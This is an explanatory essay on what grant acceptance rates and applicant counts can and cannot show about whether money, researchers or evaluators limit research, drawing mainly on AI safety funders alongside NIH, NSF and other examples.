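# What grant acceptance rates and applicant pools show about the limits on research

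## How does a grant round work, and what could be holding research back?

A research grant is money that a government agency, foundation or charitable fund gives someone for a stated piece of work, without expecting repayment. Grants fund much academic research and a good deal of research by people working alone or in small non-profits. Funders generally receive more applications than they fund. People arguing about what a field lacks often cite the acceptance rate, which is the number of grants made divided by the number of applications received.

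An acceptance rate alone doesn't show what is holding research back, because it doesn't show whether the refused proposals were good. Suppose a funder turns down four applications in five. Money may be short, so that the funder had to refuse good proposals it could not pay for. Good researchers may be short instead, if the funder was ready to pay for more research but found only a fifth of the applicants worth funding. It is also possible that the funder had too few people to judge the proposals, and turned down some that nobody had time to read properly.

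Outsiders can seldom check this. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), an essay from inside one small fund, acknowledges that new grantmakers find it hard to learn whether another funder even looked at an application. It says applications are refused mainly because the funder judges that the expected results don't justify the cost. That doesn't settle the matter either, since whether a result justifies its cost depends on both the proposal and what else the funder could buy with the money.

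### From call to grant

The Alignment Project is a fund for research on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and foundations. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes the first round step by step. One possible applicant is a university mathematician with an idea that fits the fund's aims.

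The applicant started with the call, the public notice in which a funder says what it will pay for. AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million in most cases, listed its research priorities and gave people six weeks to apply. She first had to confirm that she was applying through an academic institution, a registered non-profit or a company, so a researcher without an organisation could not apply. She then filled in an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, up to 500 on what she would deliver and when, up to 200 on the budget, and a list of the five most relevant things she and her collaborators had produced.

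A funder's applicant pool is the people and projects that apply to it in a given period. Some applications are desk rejected, which means the funder turns them down after an initial check without fully assessing them, usually because they are out of scope. The applicant learns nothing from a desk rejection about the quality of her idea.

AISI's reviewers judged the expressions of interest on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and the team's apparent ability to deliver, including its track record. The published timetable, which AISI drew up before anyone knew how many people would apply, allowed one week for this. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026) later reported that over 800 applied, 101 reached the full application stage and 60 received grants.

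If the mathematician made the shortlist, she had four weeks with a Research Sponsor, assigned by AISI to help her improve the plan, the budget and the case for why her results would matter. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the full proposal, and AISI also let each funder in the coalition score it by that funder's own criteria. A funder's staff can turn a middling proposal into a good one, so a round with more staff may end with more good proposals than it received.

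The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a clearer example of how opinions become a yes or a no. It made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. Zhang and Parikh (2023) explain in *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* that one fund manager weighed each application's likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and scored it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own scores. The fund made the grant if the average was above a threshold, which was 2.9 at the time. That threshold is the funder's bar, the lowest assessed quality it will fund. Scores were precise only near the bar, because managers had no reason to refine the score of an application that was clearly far above or below it. The marginal grant is the application that only just clears the bar, or the best one that doesn't.

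AISI then pays the grant monthly in arrears, against milestones, except in unusual cases. The mathematician therefore needs an employer who can cover her salary until the payments arrive.

### Money, researchers and evaluators

The two readers of the acceptance rate disagree about whether more money would produce more good research or whether that would take more people able to do the work. Let Q(M, R, E) be the amount of good research that a field produces with M in grant money, R researchers and E evaluators, the people who judge proposals. Money limits the field if Q(M + m, R, E) is noticeably larger than Q(M, R, E) for some realistic extra sum m. The tests for researchers and for evaluators work the same way, raising one input while the other two stay fixed. This marginal test doesn't depend on how good the average grant is, because a fund with an excellent record may still have nothing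 good left to fund.

Zhang and Parikh came close to testing whether money is the limit. They ranked six months of applications by score, added up the costs from the top down, and wrote fictional composites of the grants that each level of funding would cover. With $1 million for the next six months, they expected the fund to pay, for example, for someone with a machine learning doctorate to spend a year on a new way to interpret AI models ($120,000). At $5 million, it would also support a gifted recent master's graduate working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher ($75,000). At $10 million, it would also pay for a student to travel to present a paper that the managers did not think especially valuable ($2,000). A donor can see from this roughly where extra money would stop buying much. The exercise depends on the managers' own scores and assumes that a richer fund would attract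 the same applicants.

A year later, the fund's managers told donors something similar in *The Grant Decision Boundary* (2024), which describes grants they had narrowly accepted or refused. They said more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. A donor who thinks those borderline projects are good research would conclude that money was a limit on this fund.

The test for researchers is less clear-cut, because extra talent nearly always helps a little. If the money is fixed and more able people apply, they replace the weakest grantees, and the research improves even though the funder spends no more. Extra talent helps much more when money is going unspent because there are too few people to fund. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, describes a similar situation in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), reporting more promising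 projects than people to work on them.

A shortage of evaluators' time can hold research back even when money and researchers are both available. Muehlhauser (2026) argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that this is happening at Coefficient Giving, where he leads a team. He expects a new grantmaker there to move more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when the organisation hires one person fewer, the money that person would have moved usually sits in an account for another year. His post is a job advertisement, so he had good reason to put the case strongly. But Coefficient Giving had also closed a call for proposals to free its staff for other work, which it would have had little reason to do if staff time were plentiful. In September 2026 it again named staff time as the main limit on its impact. It also expects to keep refusing many proposals, even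 good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets, so a refusal from this funder is weak evidence that the applicant was no good.

### Several limits at once

In a reply to Muehlhauser, the blogger Scott Alexander, who has judged applications for another funder, questioned why a shortage of staff should leave money unspent. He listed five established organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. If that method works, he argued, Coefficient Giving could copy it, and if it doesn't, SFF should stop using it.

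Muehlhauser, who works at Coefficient Giving, offered several explanations for why a good organisation might still have a gap in its budget. It may want money from another funder, to avoid depending on one source. It may have uses for the money that are worthwhile but fall below Coefficient Giving's bar. It may have grown since its last grant, and Coefficient Giving's staff can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting in the queue. Queues and missed re-examinations reflect a shortage of evaluators, while the wish for a second funder reflects a shortage of money from other sources. Alexander's claim that these organisations could use more money and Muehlhauser's claim that Coefficient Giving struggles to distribute its own can therefore both be true.

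The limit also varies with the kind of project. Muehlhauser wants to hire people to spot gaps, find founders and help build organisations around them, which takes much more staff time per dollar than answering applications. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), the announcement of the LTFF's successor, says that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many institutional funders don't make grants of that size. A beginner may therefore be short of money while a well-known laboratory's funder is telling it to ask for more.

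What limits research can also change over time. Before November 2022 the LTFF's bar stood at 2.0, and Zhang and Parikh say that the fund never spent as much as $7.5 million in any six months of that period because too few applications cleared even that bar. By August 2023 applications had become better and more numerous, while donations had dropped. The fund had about $1 million in hand or firmly promised for the next half-year against a target of $5 million, and the bar had risen to 2.9. In less than a year, the main shortage had shifted from good applications to money. The fund still had money when it closed, however. *Closing the LTFF* (2026) explains that the managers had decided to step back and that donors had trusted them in particular to spend the money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the unspent sum at around $3.7 million and adds that the managers partly blamed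 institutional friction over certain kinds of grant, so a shortage of evaluators was only part of the problem.

Over longer periods, the three inputs affect one another. The announcement of the Transformative AI Fund treats organisations and founders as scarce, which sounds like a shortage of people, but it argues that money is the solution. Its reasoning is that the number of people who try to found something depends on what they have to give up to do it, and reliable early funding reduces that. When considering a bigger budget, it is fair to hold the number of researchers fixed over six months but not over five years, because by then some of the money will have produced more researchers. Any claim about what limits a field therefore needs to specify the period it covers.

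### What turns on the answer

A donor who believes that money is short will give to a fund. But if the fund's managers are already behind on reading applications, the gift waits in an account, and the donor might have done better to pay for another manager. Zhang and Parikh gave donors similar advice about choosing between funds, saying that those who thought another organisation's next grant would be better than the LTFF's should give to that organisation.

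People who build up a field face a similar choice, but its results take longer to appear. Courses, fellowships and mentors are the right things to fund if researchers are scarce. If money is scarce, graduates of these programmes will compete with one another for a fixed number of grants, and some will have left good jobs to do it. A funder also has to decide whether its next hire should be an assessor. It is easy to overlook that someone who can tell a good alignment proposal from a bad one could often be doing alignment research instead.

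### AI safety and its funders

AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, has a few very large funders and many small ones. Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Manifund, whose figures are often best guesses, expects about $250 million this year from the OpenAI Foundation, $200 million from Longview Philanthropy and $100 million each from Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation. These foundations mostly seek out their own grantees, so much of the field's money never passes through an open round. SFF does run open rounds, and recommended about $63 million in its main one for 2026. Lightcone Commons, a newcomer, expects its first round to total about $45 million. Individuals and new projects can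 turn to small funds such as BlueDot Impact (about $11 million expected this year) and the Transformative AI Fund (about $4 million). Governments also fund this work. Britain's Alignment Project grew to £27 million, though AISI now says on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million for a year.

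Conceptual alignment research is a small part of this. It is the study of what it would take for advanced AI to pursue the goals people intend, and it relies mainly on argument and mathematics rather than experiments on current models. Its topics include corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets its operators correct it or switch it off, and agent foundations, the theory of what it means to have goals and act on them. According to Manifund, the Corrigibility Research Fund had paid out roughly $207,000 in grants and prizes by November 2026. ILIAD also funds foundational alignment work but does not publish the size of its grants. Larger funders pay for some of this research too. For example, the Alignment Project's first awards included work in mathematics and learning theory.

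The marginal test is hard to apply here because it requires more *good* research, and the field has few agreed measures of quality. An experimenter can show that a method caught a model misbehaving, and a sceptic can rerun the experiment. A theorist produces a definition or a proof. Others can check the proof, but they have to use judgement about whether its assumptions will fit an AI system that nobody has built yet. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who advises the Alignment Project, says on AISI's website that much research is still needed just to make the aims of alignment concrete. He is speaking of the whole subject, and the problem is presumably worse in its most theoretical work. Experimenters can also more easily satisfy a funding call like AISI's, which is for projects with clear and tangible outputs on a realistic timetable.

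An outsider can learn little from a grant's low ranking. One of the LTFF's composite grants would have paid a computer science graduate $85,000 to move into agent foundations, and Zhang and Parikh placed it in the $7.5 million tier, well below the bar at the time. The imagined applicant had already received a grant to learn about machine learning safety and had little to show for it, so it is unclear whether the managers marked down the person or the subject. Two competent evaluators could read the same rejected proposals on corrigibility and disagree in the same way. One might find a dozen projects that lacked only money, while the other found a dozen people with nothing to contribute. They would then give opposite answers about what the field is short of, and neither has experimental evidence for their answer.

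## What do acceptance rates and application counts measure?

An acceptance rate depends on which applications and which grants someone counts. The Alignment Project's 60 grants are at most 7.5% of the 800 or more applications that AISI received, but 59% of the 101 on the shortlist. Both calculations are correct, so someone who thinks alignment research is badly underfunded can quote the lower figure, and someone who thinks most good proposals already find a funder can quote the higher one.

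The 7.5% is the acceptance rate for teams that filled in a short expression of interest, while the 59% is the rate for teams that AISI had already selected and whose plans and budgets its staff had then helped to improve. The acceptance rate of a single-stage fund is more fairly compared with the 7.5%. Even that comparison is rough, because a short form takes less work than a full proposal and so probably attracts more applications with little chance of success.

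The Alignment Project also grew from £15 million to £27 million before AISI announced the awards, partly because OpenAI had joined with £5.6 million. AISI's announcement describes the £27 million as the total available, while its later project page says that it awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If £27 million went to 60 projects, the average award was £450,000. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for about 33 projects, and the acceptance rate would have been about 4%. On these assumptions, money from new partners nearly doubled the acceptance rate without any change in the applications.

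AISI's announcement doesn't include the scores of the 41 rejected full proposals, so an outsider can't tell whether another £12 million would have funded another 27 good projects or gone unspent.

### Rounds with several stages

The small AI safety fund grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, has published enough data to show where its applications dropped out. It gave away $1 million in its first round, which closed in July 2026. According to Manifund, it received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the fund gave grants to 33. Its acceptance rate was 5.7% for all applications, 7.5% for those that passed screening and 36% for those that reviewers endorsed.

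The gap between 91 and 33 is more useful than any of the three percentages. It means that 58 projects had a reviewer's backing but got no grant, in a round where all the money was spent. This is some evidence that the round was short of money, but it isn't conclusive. Endorsing a project is easier than paying for it, so some of the 58 might still have gone unfunded with a larger budget.

The closest thing to an acceptance rate for conceptual alignment research comes from the Corrigibility Research Fund. Its first round awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, or fewer than 8%. Manifund's summary does not include how many applicants proposed work on corrigibility, or how many the fund's manager would have liked to support with a larger budget. Both numbers matter when using the acceptance rate to argue about what this kind of research lacks.

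Some funders screen applications before evaluating them, which can affect the acceptance rate. SFF guarantees a place in its main rounds to applicants who have won a Speculation Grant, a quick grant that any one of about 40 people can approve from a personal budget. It says that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. An acceptance rate based on evaluated applications would therefore describe a group in which nearly all applicants had already won a grant. Coefficient Giving automatically filters out submissions that are off topic or look AI-generated in Project Tailwind, its 2026 call for people to found AI safety organisations. Including those submissions in the total could change the published rate a lot.

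### Desk rejections, referrals and withdrawals

In 2022, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave an unusually full breakdown of applications to a programme that funded outreach and community-building. The programme had received 94 applications in about a year, of which about 24 seemed unrelated to its aims. Of the other 70, staff funded 25, rejected 28 and referred 15 to two smaller funds, including the LTFF. They were still evaluating one, and one applicant had apparently withdrawn.

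The acceptance rate is 27% if all 94 applications count and 36% if only the 70 relevant ones do. People in the field later cited a rate of 47% (25 out of 53), which they wrongly described as the rate after desk rejections. The 53 are the applications that Open Philanthropy funded or rejected, so the figure leaves out the referrals, the withdrawal and the unfinished case as well as the irrelevant applications.

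How to count the referrals depends on the question. A donor to Open Philanthropy may reasonably count them as refusals, but someone asking whether good projects go unfunded has to find out whether the two smaller funds supported them. If those funds supported all 15, then 40 of the 70 relevant projects (57%) got a grant. If they supported none, 25 did (36%). Open Philanthropy also stated that the number and quality of applications, not money, limited this programme, which may well have been true but can't be inferred from these percentages.

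Withdrawals also distort the acceptance rate. By its own rough count, the LTFF received about 911 applications in 2023, including withdrawn ones, and funded about 196, or 22%. People often withdraw because another funder has said yes, which lowers the LTFF's acceptance rate even though the research is fully funded.

One applicant for a biosecurity grant asked the LTFF for a year's stipend and then, while the fund was still deciding, found another funder for most of the year. The applicant asked for the difference, and the LTFF paid $17,000. This counts as a successful application in the fund's figures. If the other funder had covered the whole year, it would probably have been counted as an application that the LTFF didn't fund, even though the same person would have been doing the same work.

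Desk rejections make the largest difference to the acceptance rate. EA Funds, the organisation that housed the LTFF, ran two other funds whose reports give the rate with and without them. The LTFF figures below come from *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024). Those for the Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community-building, come from *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* (Linch, 2024). Zhang, who posts as Linch, also wrote the report on the Animal Welfare Fund. The number of desk rejections is the difference between the application totals with and without them.

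| Fund and period | Applications | Desk rejections | Grants approved | Rate with desk rejections | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF, May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 153 | 159 | 19.3% | 23.7% |
| Infrastructure Fund, June 2023 to March 2024 | 266 | 93 | 49 | 18.4% | 28.3% |
| Animal Welfare Fund, May 2022 to March 2024 | 685 | 276 | 111 | 16.2% | 27.1% |

The LTFF had the highest acceptance rate of the three funds when every application is counted, but the lowest when desk rejections are excluded. The ranking reverses because the Animal Welfare Fund desk-rejected 40% of its applications and the LTFF only 19%. The right-hand column is more useful to a researcher with a relevant project, since she isn't competing with the hopeless applications.

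The acceptance rate without desk rejections is also an imperfect measure, because the funder decides what counts as a desk rejection. An LTFF manager once gave applications about animal shelters and criminal justice reform as typical examples, and knew of no formal policy. Most cases are probably as clear as those. But if the LTFF had desk-rejected another 100 of the weak applications that it assessed and refused, this rate would have risen from 23.7% to 27.8% even though no more researchers would have received grants.

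### The LTFF's rate over time

Comparing acceptance rates within one fund should be safer than comparing them across funds. For the LTFF it is somewhat safer, but the reported rates for nearly the same period still range from 30% to 50%. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund accepted 263 of 878 applications, or 30%, with an average grant of about $35,000. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers those months and three more, from January 2022 to April 2023, and gives an acceptance rate of 37.4% including desk rejections and 50.0% excluding them.

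Desk rejections account for the whole difference between 50% and 37%. The difference between 37% and 30% is harder to explain. Bergal and colleagues report an average of 69 applications a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023, which makes nearly 1,200 for the whole period. The fund paid out 327 grants, about 27% of 1,200. Perhaps the 37.4% leaves out applications that were still pending or had been withdrawn. It may also include grants that the fund had approved but not yet paid. There were some of these in this period and also in the next, when the fund approved 159 grants and paid 141.

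It is therefore best to compare only the two payout reports, which at least present their rates in the same form. From the first report to the second, the acceptance rate fell from 37.4% to 19.3% with desk rejections included, and from 50.0% to 23.7% without them. Someone who saw only these percentages might think the fund had received a large influx of weak applicants.

The LTFF received about 75 applications a month in the later period, a few more than in 2022 and fewer than in early 2023. But the number of grants it paid fell from about 20 a month to about 13, while the average grant stayed close to $38,000.

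The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022 as money became scarcer, and Bergal and colleagues estimated that the new bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year. By the summer of 2023 they had also put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that cleared the bar, because they were unsure of their future income. The fund's managers considered even these applications good enough to pay for, so the shortage of money probably explains most of the fall in the acceptance rate. The evidence for this is the managers' account of their budget and decisions, since the acceptance rate would have looked the same if applications had got worse.

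The LTFF's acceptance rate had risen in earlier years. *The Long-Term Future Fund has room for more funding, right now* (abergal, 2021) reports that the fund supported 13 of 91 applications, or 14%, in its April 2019 round. In early 2021 it received 129 applications, desk-rejected 33 and expected to fund 20 to 30, or 16% to 23% of the total. Applications then roughly doubled, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, and the acceptance rate rose again. The rate doesn't have to fall when applications increase, as long as funding and the number of good projects grow at least as fast.

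The series stops in March 2024. Manifund found no narrative payout report from the LTFF after that date. It found public records of 20 grants worth $1.2 million in 2025 and 13 worth $0.69 million in 2026. The fund's own chart, however, shows 18 grants worth $1.52 million for 2026. These figures cover grants but not applications, so they can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate. The drop in grants is also weak evidence about applicants, because the fund was on its way to closing.

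Even if the missing totals were available, 2025 would be hard to compare with earlier years. At the start of that year, the Long-Term Future Fund switched from considering applications as they arrived to considering them in rounds, and it expected to carry most of the promising applications it already had into the first round. An application could arrive in 2024 and get its answer in 2025, so a careless count might include it in both years or neither. The fund also kept a fast track for urgent projects but warned that the bar there would be substantially higher, so two equally good proposals could have different odds in the same month. Better figures may come from the quarterly reports promised in the announcement of the Transformative AI Fund, the first of which is due before the end of 2026.

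### Applications and applicants

The figures so far count applications, but claims about a shortage of researchers are about the number of people. One researcher, Logan Smith, may account for up to four successful applications, because the LTFF supported his work on making language models easier to interpret with $40,000 every six months for two years. The LTFF also paid $100,000 for half of Vanessa Kosoy's stipend over two years, while the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, paid the other half. Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents and is one of the better-known people in conceptual alignment research. Adding up the projects that each organisation supports would count her twice. In a field this small, a few such cases could noticeably change the total.

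Refused applicants can be counted even more often. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it transferred almost all its applications to Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent. It kept considering the pending ones for its own remaining money and said it might pass promising ones to the Transformative AI Fund. Lightcone Commons also imports applications from Manifund and grantmaking.ai. A single proposal can now be refused several times without its author applying again, so adding up the applications that AI safety funders received in 2026 would greatly overstate the number of projects looking for money.

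When researchers each send more applications for the same number of grants, the acceptance rate falls, even though the share of researchers who get a grant may not change. Suppose 100 researchers each send one application, and funders make 20 grants to 20 different people. The acceptance rate and the share of researchers funded are both 20%. If each researcher instead applies to three funders, and the same 20 people win the same 20 grants, the acceptance rate drops to 20 out of 300, or 6.7%, but the share funded is still 20%. In general, if N people send k applications each and funders make G grants, all to different people, the acceptance rate is G/(N × k) and the share of people funded is G/N.

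The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research in the United States, publishes one rate for applications and another for people. Its success rate is the number of applications it funds in a year divided by the number it reviews, counting a project resubmitted in the same year only once. Its cumulative investigator rate is the number of people who got a grant over five years divided by the number who sought one. Michael Lauer, who then ran the NIH's outside grants, reported in *How Many Researchers?* (2016) that the investigator rate was 31% in 2015. The success rate for the same class of grants that year was about 18%.

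The rate for people is higher mainly because a researcher who fails in one year can try again in the next. It had still fallen from 43% in 2003. Lauer traced the fall to the number of applicants, which had grown by about half while the number of people with grants had hardly changed. This growth is much stronger evidence than the success rate alone that researchers were competing harder for money, because repeated applications by the same people don't increase the number of applicants. It still doesn't show how many of the unsuccessful applicants had good projects.

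Many American families made the same mistake about college admissions, concluding from decades of falling admission rates at famous colleges that getting into college had become much harder. In *The Changing Selectivity of American Colleges* (2009), the economist Caroline Hoxby measured each college's selectivity by its students' standardized test scores rather than by how many applicants it turned away. She found that only about the top tenth of colleges had become substantially more selective since 1962, and that at least half had become less selective.

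Hoxby's explanation is that strong students used to go to a college near home. Once they could travel cheaply and find out about colleges across the country, more of them applied to the same few places. Admission rates fell partly because each student applied to more colleges, and a college can turn away more people even if no more people want a degree.

The comparison with grants isn't exact, since a student can attend only one college, while a researcher can hold two grants or split a salary between funders. But Hoxby's approach carries over quite well. She looked at how good the admitted students were instead of what proportion of applicants the colleges refused. The equivalent for a grant fund would be to compare the weakest projects it funds in different years, which is harder than comparing test scores, especially for theoretical work.

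### Why the number of applications changes

Even a count of separate people would not measure the supply of good projects, because the decision to apply depends on how the funder runs its programme. Eric Hand reported in *Science* in 2016 that proposals to four earth science programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) fell after it removed their deadlines, from 804 in 2014 to 327 in the eleven months from April 2015.

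The number of earth science proposals fell by more than half in a year without the field losing that share of its ideas. A deadline gives people a reason to submit a proposal whether or not it is ready. Without one, some wait until they have a proposal they believe in. Others may only have delayed applying, so the fall might have been smaller over a longer period. The effect on the acceptance rate is large in any case. If the programmes had money for 160 grants in both periods (an invented figure), they would have gone from funding 20% of proposals to funding 49%, while quite possibly funding the same 160 projects. The LTFF made the opposite change in 2025 when it brought back deadlines. If its applications had then risen, that alone would not have shown that the field was growing.

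More funding leads to more applications. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 and then roughly froze it. During the doubling, universities had built laboratories and hired researchers, who then needed grants. Applications for the NIH's main class of research grants rose from about 35,000 in 2003 to about 46,000 in 2006, and the success rate fell from 30% to 20%. The number of new grants also fell, from a little over 10,000 to a little over 9,000, because instalments on earlier grants were using up the budget.

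With 9,000 grants and the old number of applications, the success rate would have been about 26%, so the cut in grants accounts for roughly four of the ten percentage points and the extra applications account for the other six. Money was short for researchers in 2006, even though the NIH had about twice as much as in 1998, when the success rate was around 31%. A low rate a few years after a large increase in funding may reflect how many people the increase drew in.

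The time needed to write an application used to limit how many anyone could send. AI systems that draft text have weakened that limit. The NIH reported in a July 2025 notice, *Supporting Fairness and Originality in NIH Research Applications*, that some researchers had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round. From 25 September 2025 it limited each principal investigator, the person who leads a project, to six applications a year. It also said it would not consider applications that AI had substantially written. The NIH said few researchers had been sending more than six, so the cap may not reduce the total by much. To the extent that it does, the success rate will rise a little without any improvement in research or increase in the budget.

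Small funders that accept applications from anyone have fewer defences. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), from the grants programme run by Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports 654 applications and 42 grants, an acceptance rate of 6.4%. Alexander told rejected applicants that many of their ideas were great and that a few of them had delusions brought on by chatbots. The 612 rejections include both groups. An LTFF manager likewise thought that spam had increased over the years and partly explained the fund's lower acceptance rate in 2023. Neither funder has published a figure for AI-written applications, and a guess would be unreliable because good researchers may also use AI to edit their prose.

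The largest recent jump in applications came in Europe. The European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships, which pay researchers with a doctorate to work in another country, received 17,058 applications in 2025, up from an already high 10,360 in 2024. The European Commission funded just under 1,700 of the 2024 applications, or about 16%. Funding the same number from 2025 would lower the rate to about 10%.

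The world's supply of promising young scientists is unlikely to have grown by 65% in twelve months. AI probably made it easier to write a proposal, and cuts to American science gave scientists there a reason to look abroad. If AI tools account for the increase, the extra proposals may do little more than add to the assessors' reading. If scientists leaving the United States account for it, many of the additional applicants could be excellent, and the Commission would be turning away better people than before. The total of 17,058 is consistent with either explanation or a mixture of both. Data on where the applicants had been working and how assessors scored them would help distinguish between the explanations.

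The success rate can also drop when applications and budgets stay the same. The NIH normally pays for a five-year grant one year at a time. In 2025, on instructions from the White House, it began to pay for many more of its new grants in full at the start. Suppose an institute has $10 million for new grants, each costing $500,000 a year for five years. If it pays yearly, it can start 20 projects. If it spends half the money on grants paid in full, at $2.5 million each, it can start two of those and ten paid yearly. With 100 applicants, the success rate falls from 20% to 12%.

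The eight projects that lose out in this example are as good as they would have been the year before, and the institute has the same amount to spend. But it has committed less of its future budget, so it should be able to start more projects in later years. Total research over five years might hardly change, but a young researcher whose contract runs out in the first year may have left science by the time those extra projects start.

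## Can shortages of money, researchers and evaluators produce the same acceptance rate?

A real fund's acceptance rate changes for several reasons at once, so it helps to start with an invented one. This fund has a budget of B and receives N applications, each for a project that costs c. Its staff can tell exactly which projects meet its standard for funding.

If more projects meet a fund's standard than it can afford, it spends its whole budget B on B/c grants, where c is the cost of each grant. With N applications, its acceptance rate is B/(cN), which does not depend on the quality of the applications.

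If the fund can afford every project that clears the bar, it funds them all, and its acceptance rate is s, the share of applications above the bar. In this case the rate doesn't depend on the budget, so a donor could double the fund's money without changing the rate.

A reported rate of 20% could be either of these quantities.

A shortage of staff can also set the rate. If the staff have time to assess only F files, which they pick at random, they will find about sF good projects, and the rate can't be higher than sF/N. The full formula is

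acceptance rate = the smaller of B/(cN) and sF/N.

When the staff read everything, F equals N and the second term is just s.

### Three funds that accept 20%

Three funds could each receive 100 applications for $50,000 projects and make 20 grants. The first could have 60 good applications but only $1 million. The second could have $3 million, enough for 60 grants, but only 20 good applications. The third could have 60 good applications and $3 million, but only enough staff to assess 33 applications, of which about 20 are good.

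The right-hand columns show how many more grants each fund would make if it had another $500,000, ten more good applications or twice the staff.

| What the fund lacks | Good applications | Budget | Files assessed | Grants | With $500,000 more | With ten more good applications | With twice the staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 60 | $1 million | 100 | 20 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Good applicants | 20 | $3 million | 100 | 20 | 0 | +10 | 0 |
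| Staff | 60 | $3 million | 33 | 20 | 0 | about +1 | about +20 |

The ten new applicants add about one grant at the understaffed fund. It reads 33 applications at random, and now that 70 of its 110 applications are good, those 33 include about 21 good ones instead of about 20. With twice the staff, the fund would read 66 of the original 100 applications and find about 40 good ones.

Each of the three funds refuses 80 projects. At the fund with few good applicants, none of the refused projects were good, but at each of the other two, 40 were. A $500,000 donation to the understaffed fund would only add to the $2 million it already can't spend.

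The example assumes that every project is either good or not, that staff cost nothing and never misjudge a project, and that people apply in the same numbers whatever their chances. If good projects differed in quality, ten better applicants would also help the fund that is short of money, by replacing its weakest grantees. Real staff would also skim the applications before choosing which to read closely. If they skimmed perfectly, the 33 applications they read closely would all be good and the fund would accept 33%.

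The answers also hold only for changes of about this size. Another $2 million would let the poorest fund pay for all 60 of its good projects, but more money than that would not help it. If the understaffed fund could read all its files, it would make 60 grants, which would use up both its money and its good applications.

### How much a rate should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much evidence an acceptance rate provides. Suppose a donor is deciding whether a fund is short of money or short of good applicants. After learning the acceptance rate, the donor should update the odds as follows:

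new odds = old odds × P(rate, if money is short) / P(rate, if good applicants are short).

The fraction, called the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the observed acceptance rate would be under each explanation. The invented funds are certain to accept about 20% of applications whichever shortage they have, so the ratio is 1. A donor who thought a shortage of money was twice as likely as a shortage of applicants should still think so after learning the rate.

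For real funds, the likelihood ratio is unlikely to be exactly 1. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30% of funds short of money have acceptance rates near 20%, compared with 20% of funds short of good applicants. The ratio is then 1.5, and a donor who began at even odds and saw a rate near 20% should raise the probability that money is short only from 50% to 60%. To calculate the ratio for a real fund, the donor would need data on other funds whose shortages someone had already established by other means.

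Very high acceptance rates are more informative than low ones because they limit how many good applications a fund can have rejected. A fund that accepts 90 of 100 applications has rejected at most ten good ones, while a fund that accepts four could have rejected anywhere from none to 96. Even a high rate doesn't show how many good candidates never applied.

### Why good results don't reveal the bar

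A donor might try to solve this problem by looking at how the grants turned out. If a fund's projects nearly always succeed, it seems to set a high bar and is presumably turning away good work. The economist Gary Becker proposed a similar test for discrimination in lending, which compares how often different groups repay their loans. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender seems to have demanded more of minority applicants.

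Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, use police searches of cars to show how this can go wrong. Suppose that white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search everyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of their searches of white drivers and 50% of their searches of black drivers. They used the same bar for both groups, but the averages make it look as if they were harder on black drivers. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. The average includes everyone who cleared the bar, however far above it they were, so it is a poor guide to the people right at the bar.

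Suppose two funds each receive 100 applications and each pay for 20 projects that have a 75% chance of success. At the first fund, the 80 refused projects each have a 1% chance. At the second, 40 of the refused projects also have a 75% chance, but the fund ran out of money. Both funds have a 20% acceptance rate and the same expected success rate, but one more grant would almost certainly be wasted at the first fund and would probably succeed at the second.

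Another of Simoiu and colleagues' examples has two imaginary groups, red drivers and blue drivers. Officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches, respectively. These figures are consistent with officers searching red drivers when the chance of contraband is at least 30% and blue drivers when it is at least 35%, which is harder on the red group. They are equally consistent with a bar of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, which is harder on the blue group. The second version works because guilty and innocent blue drivers are easier to tell apart. A fund's acceptance rate is like the search rate, and its grantees' success rate is like the rate at which searches find contraband. Even if a fund published both rates, an outsider wouldn't know its bar for accepting applications.

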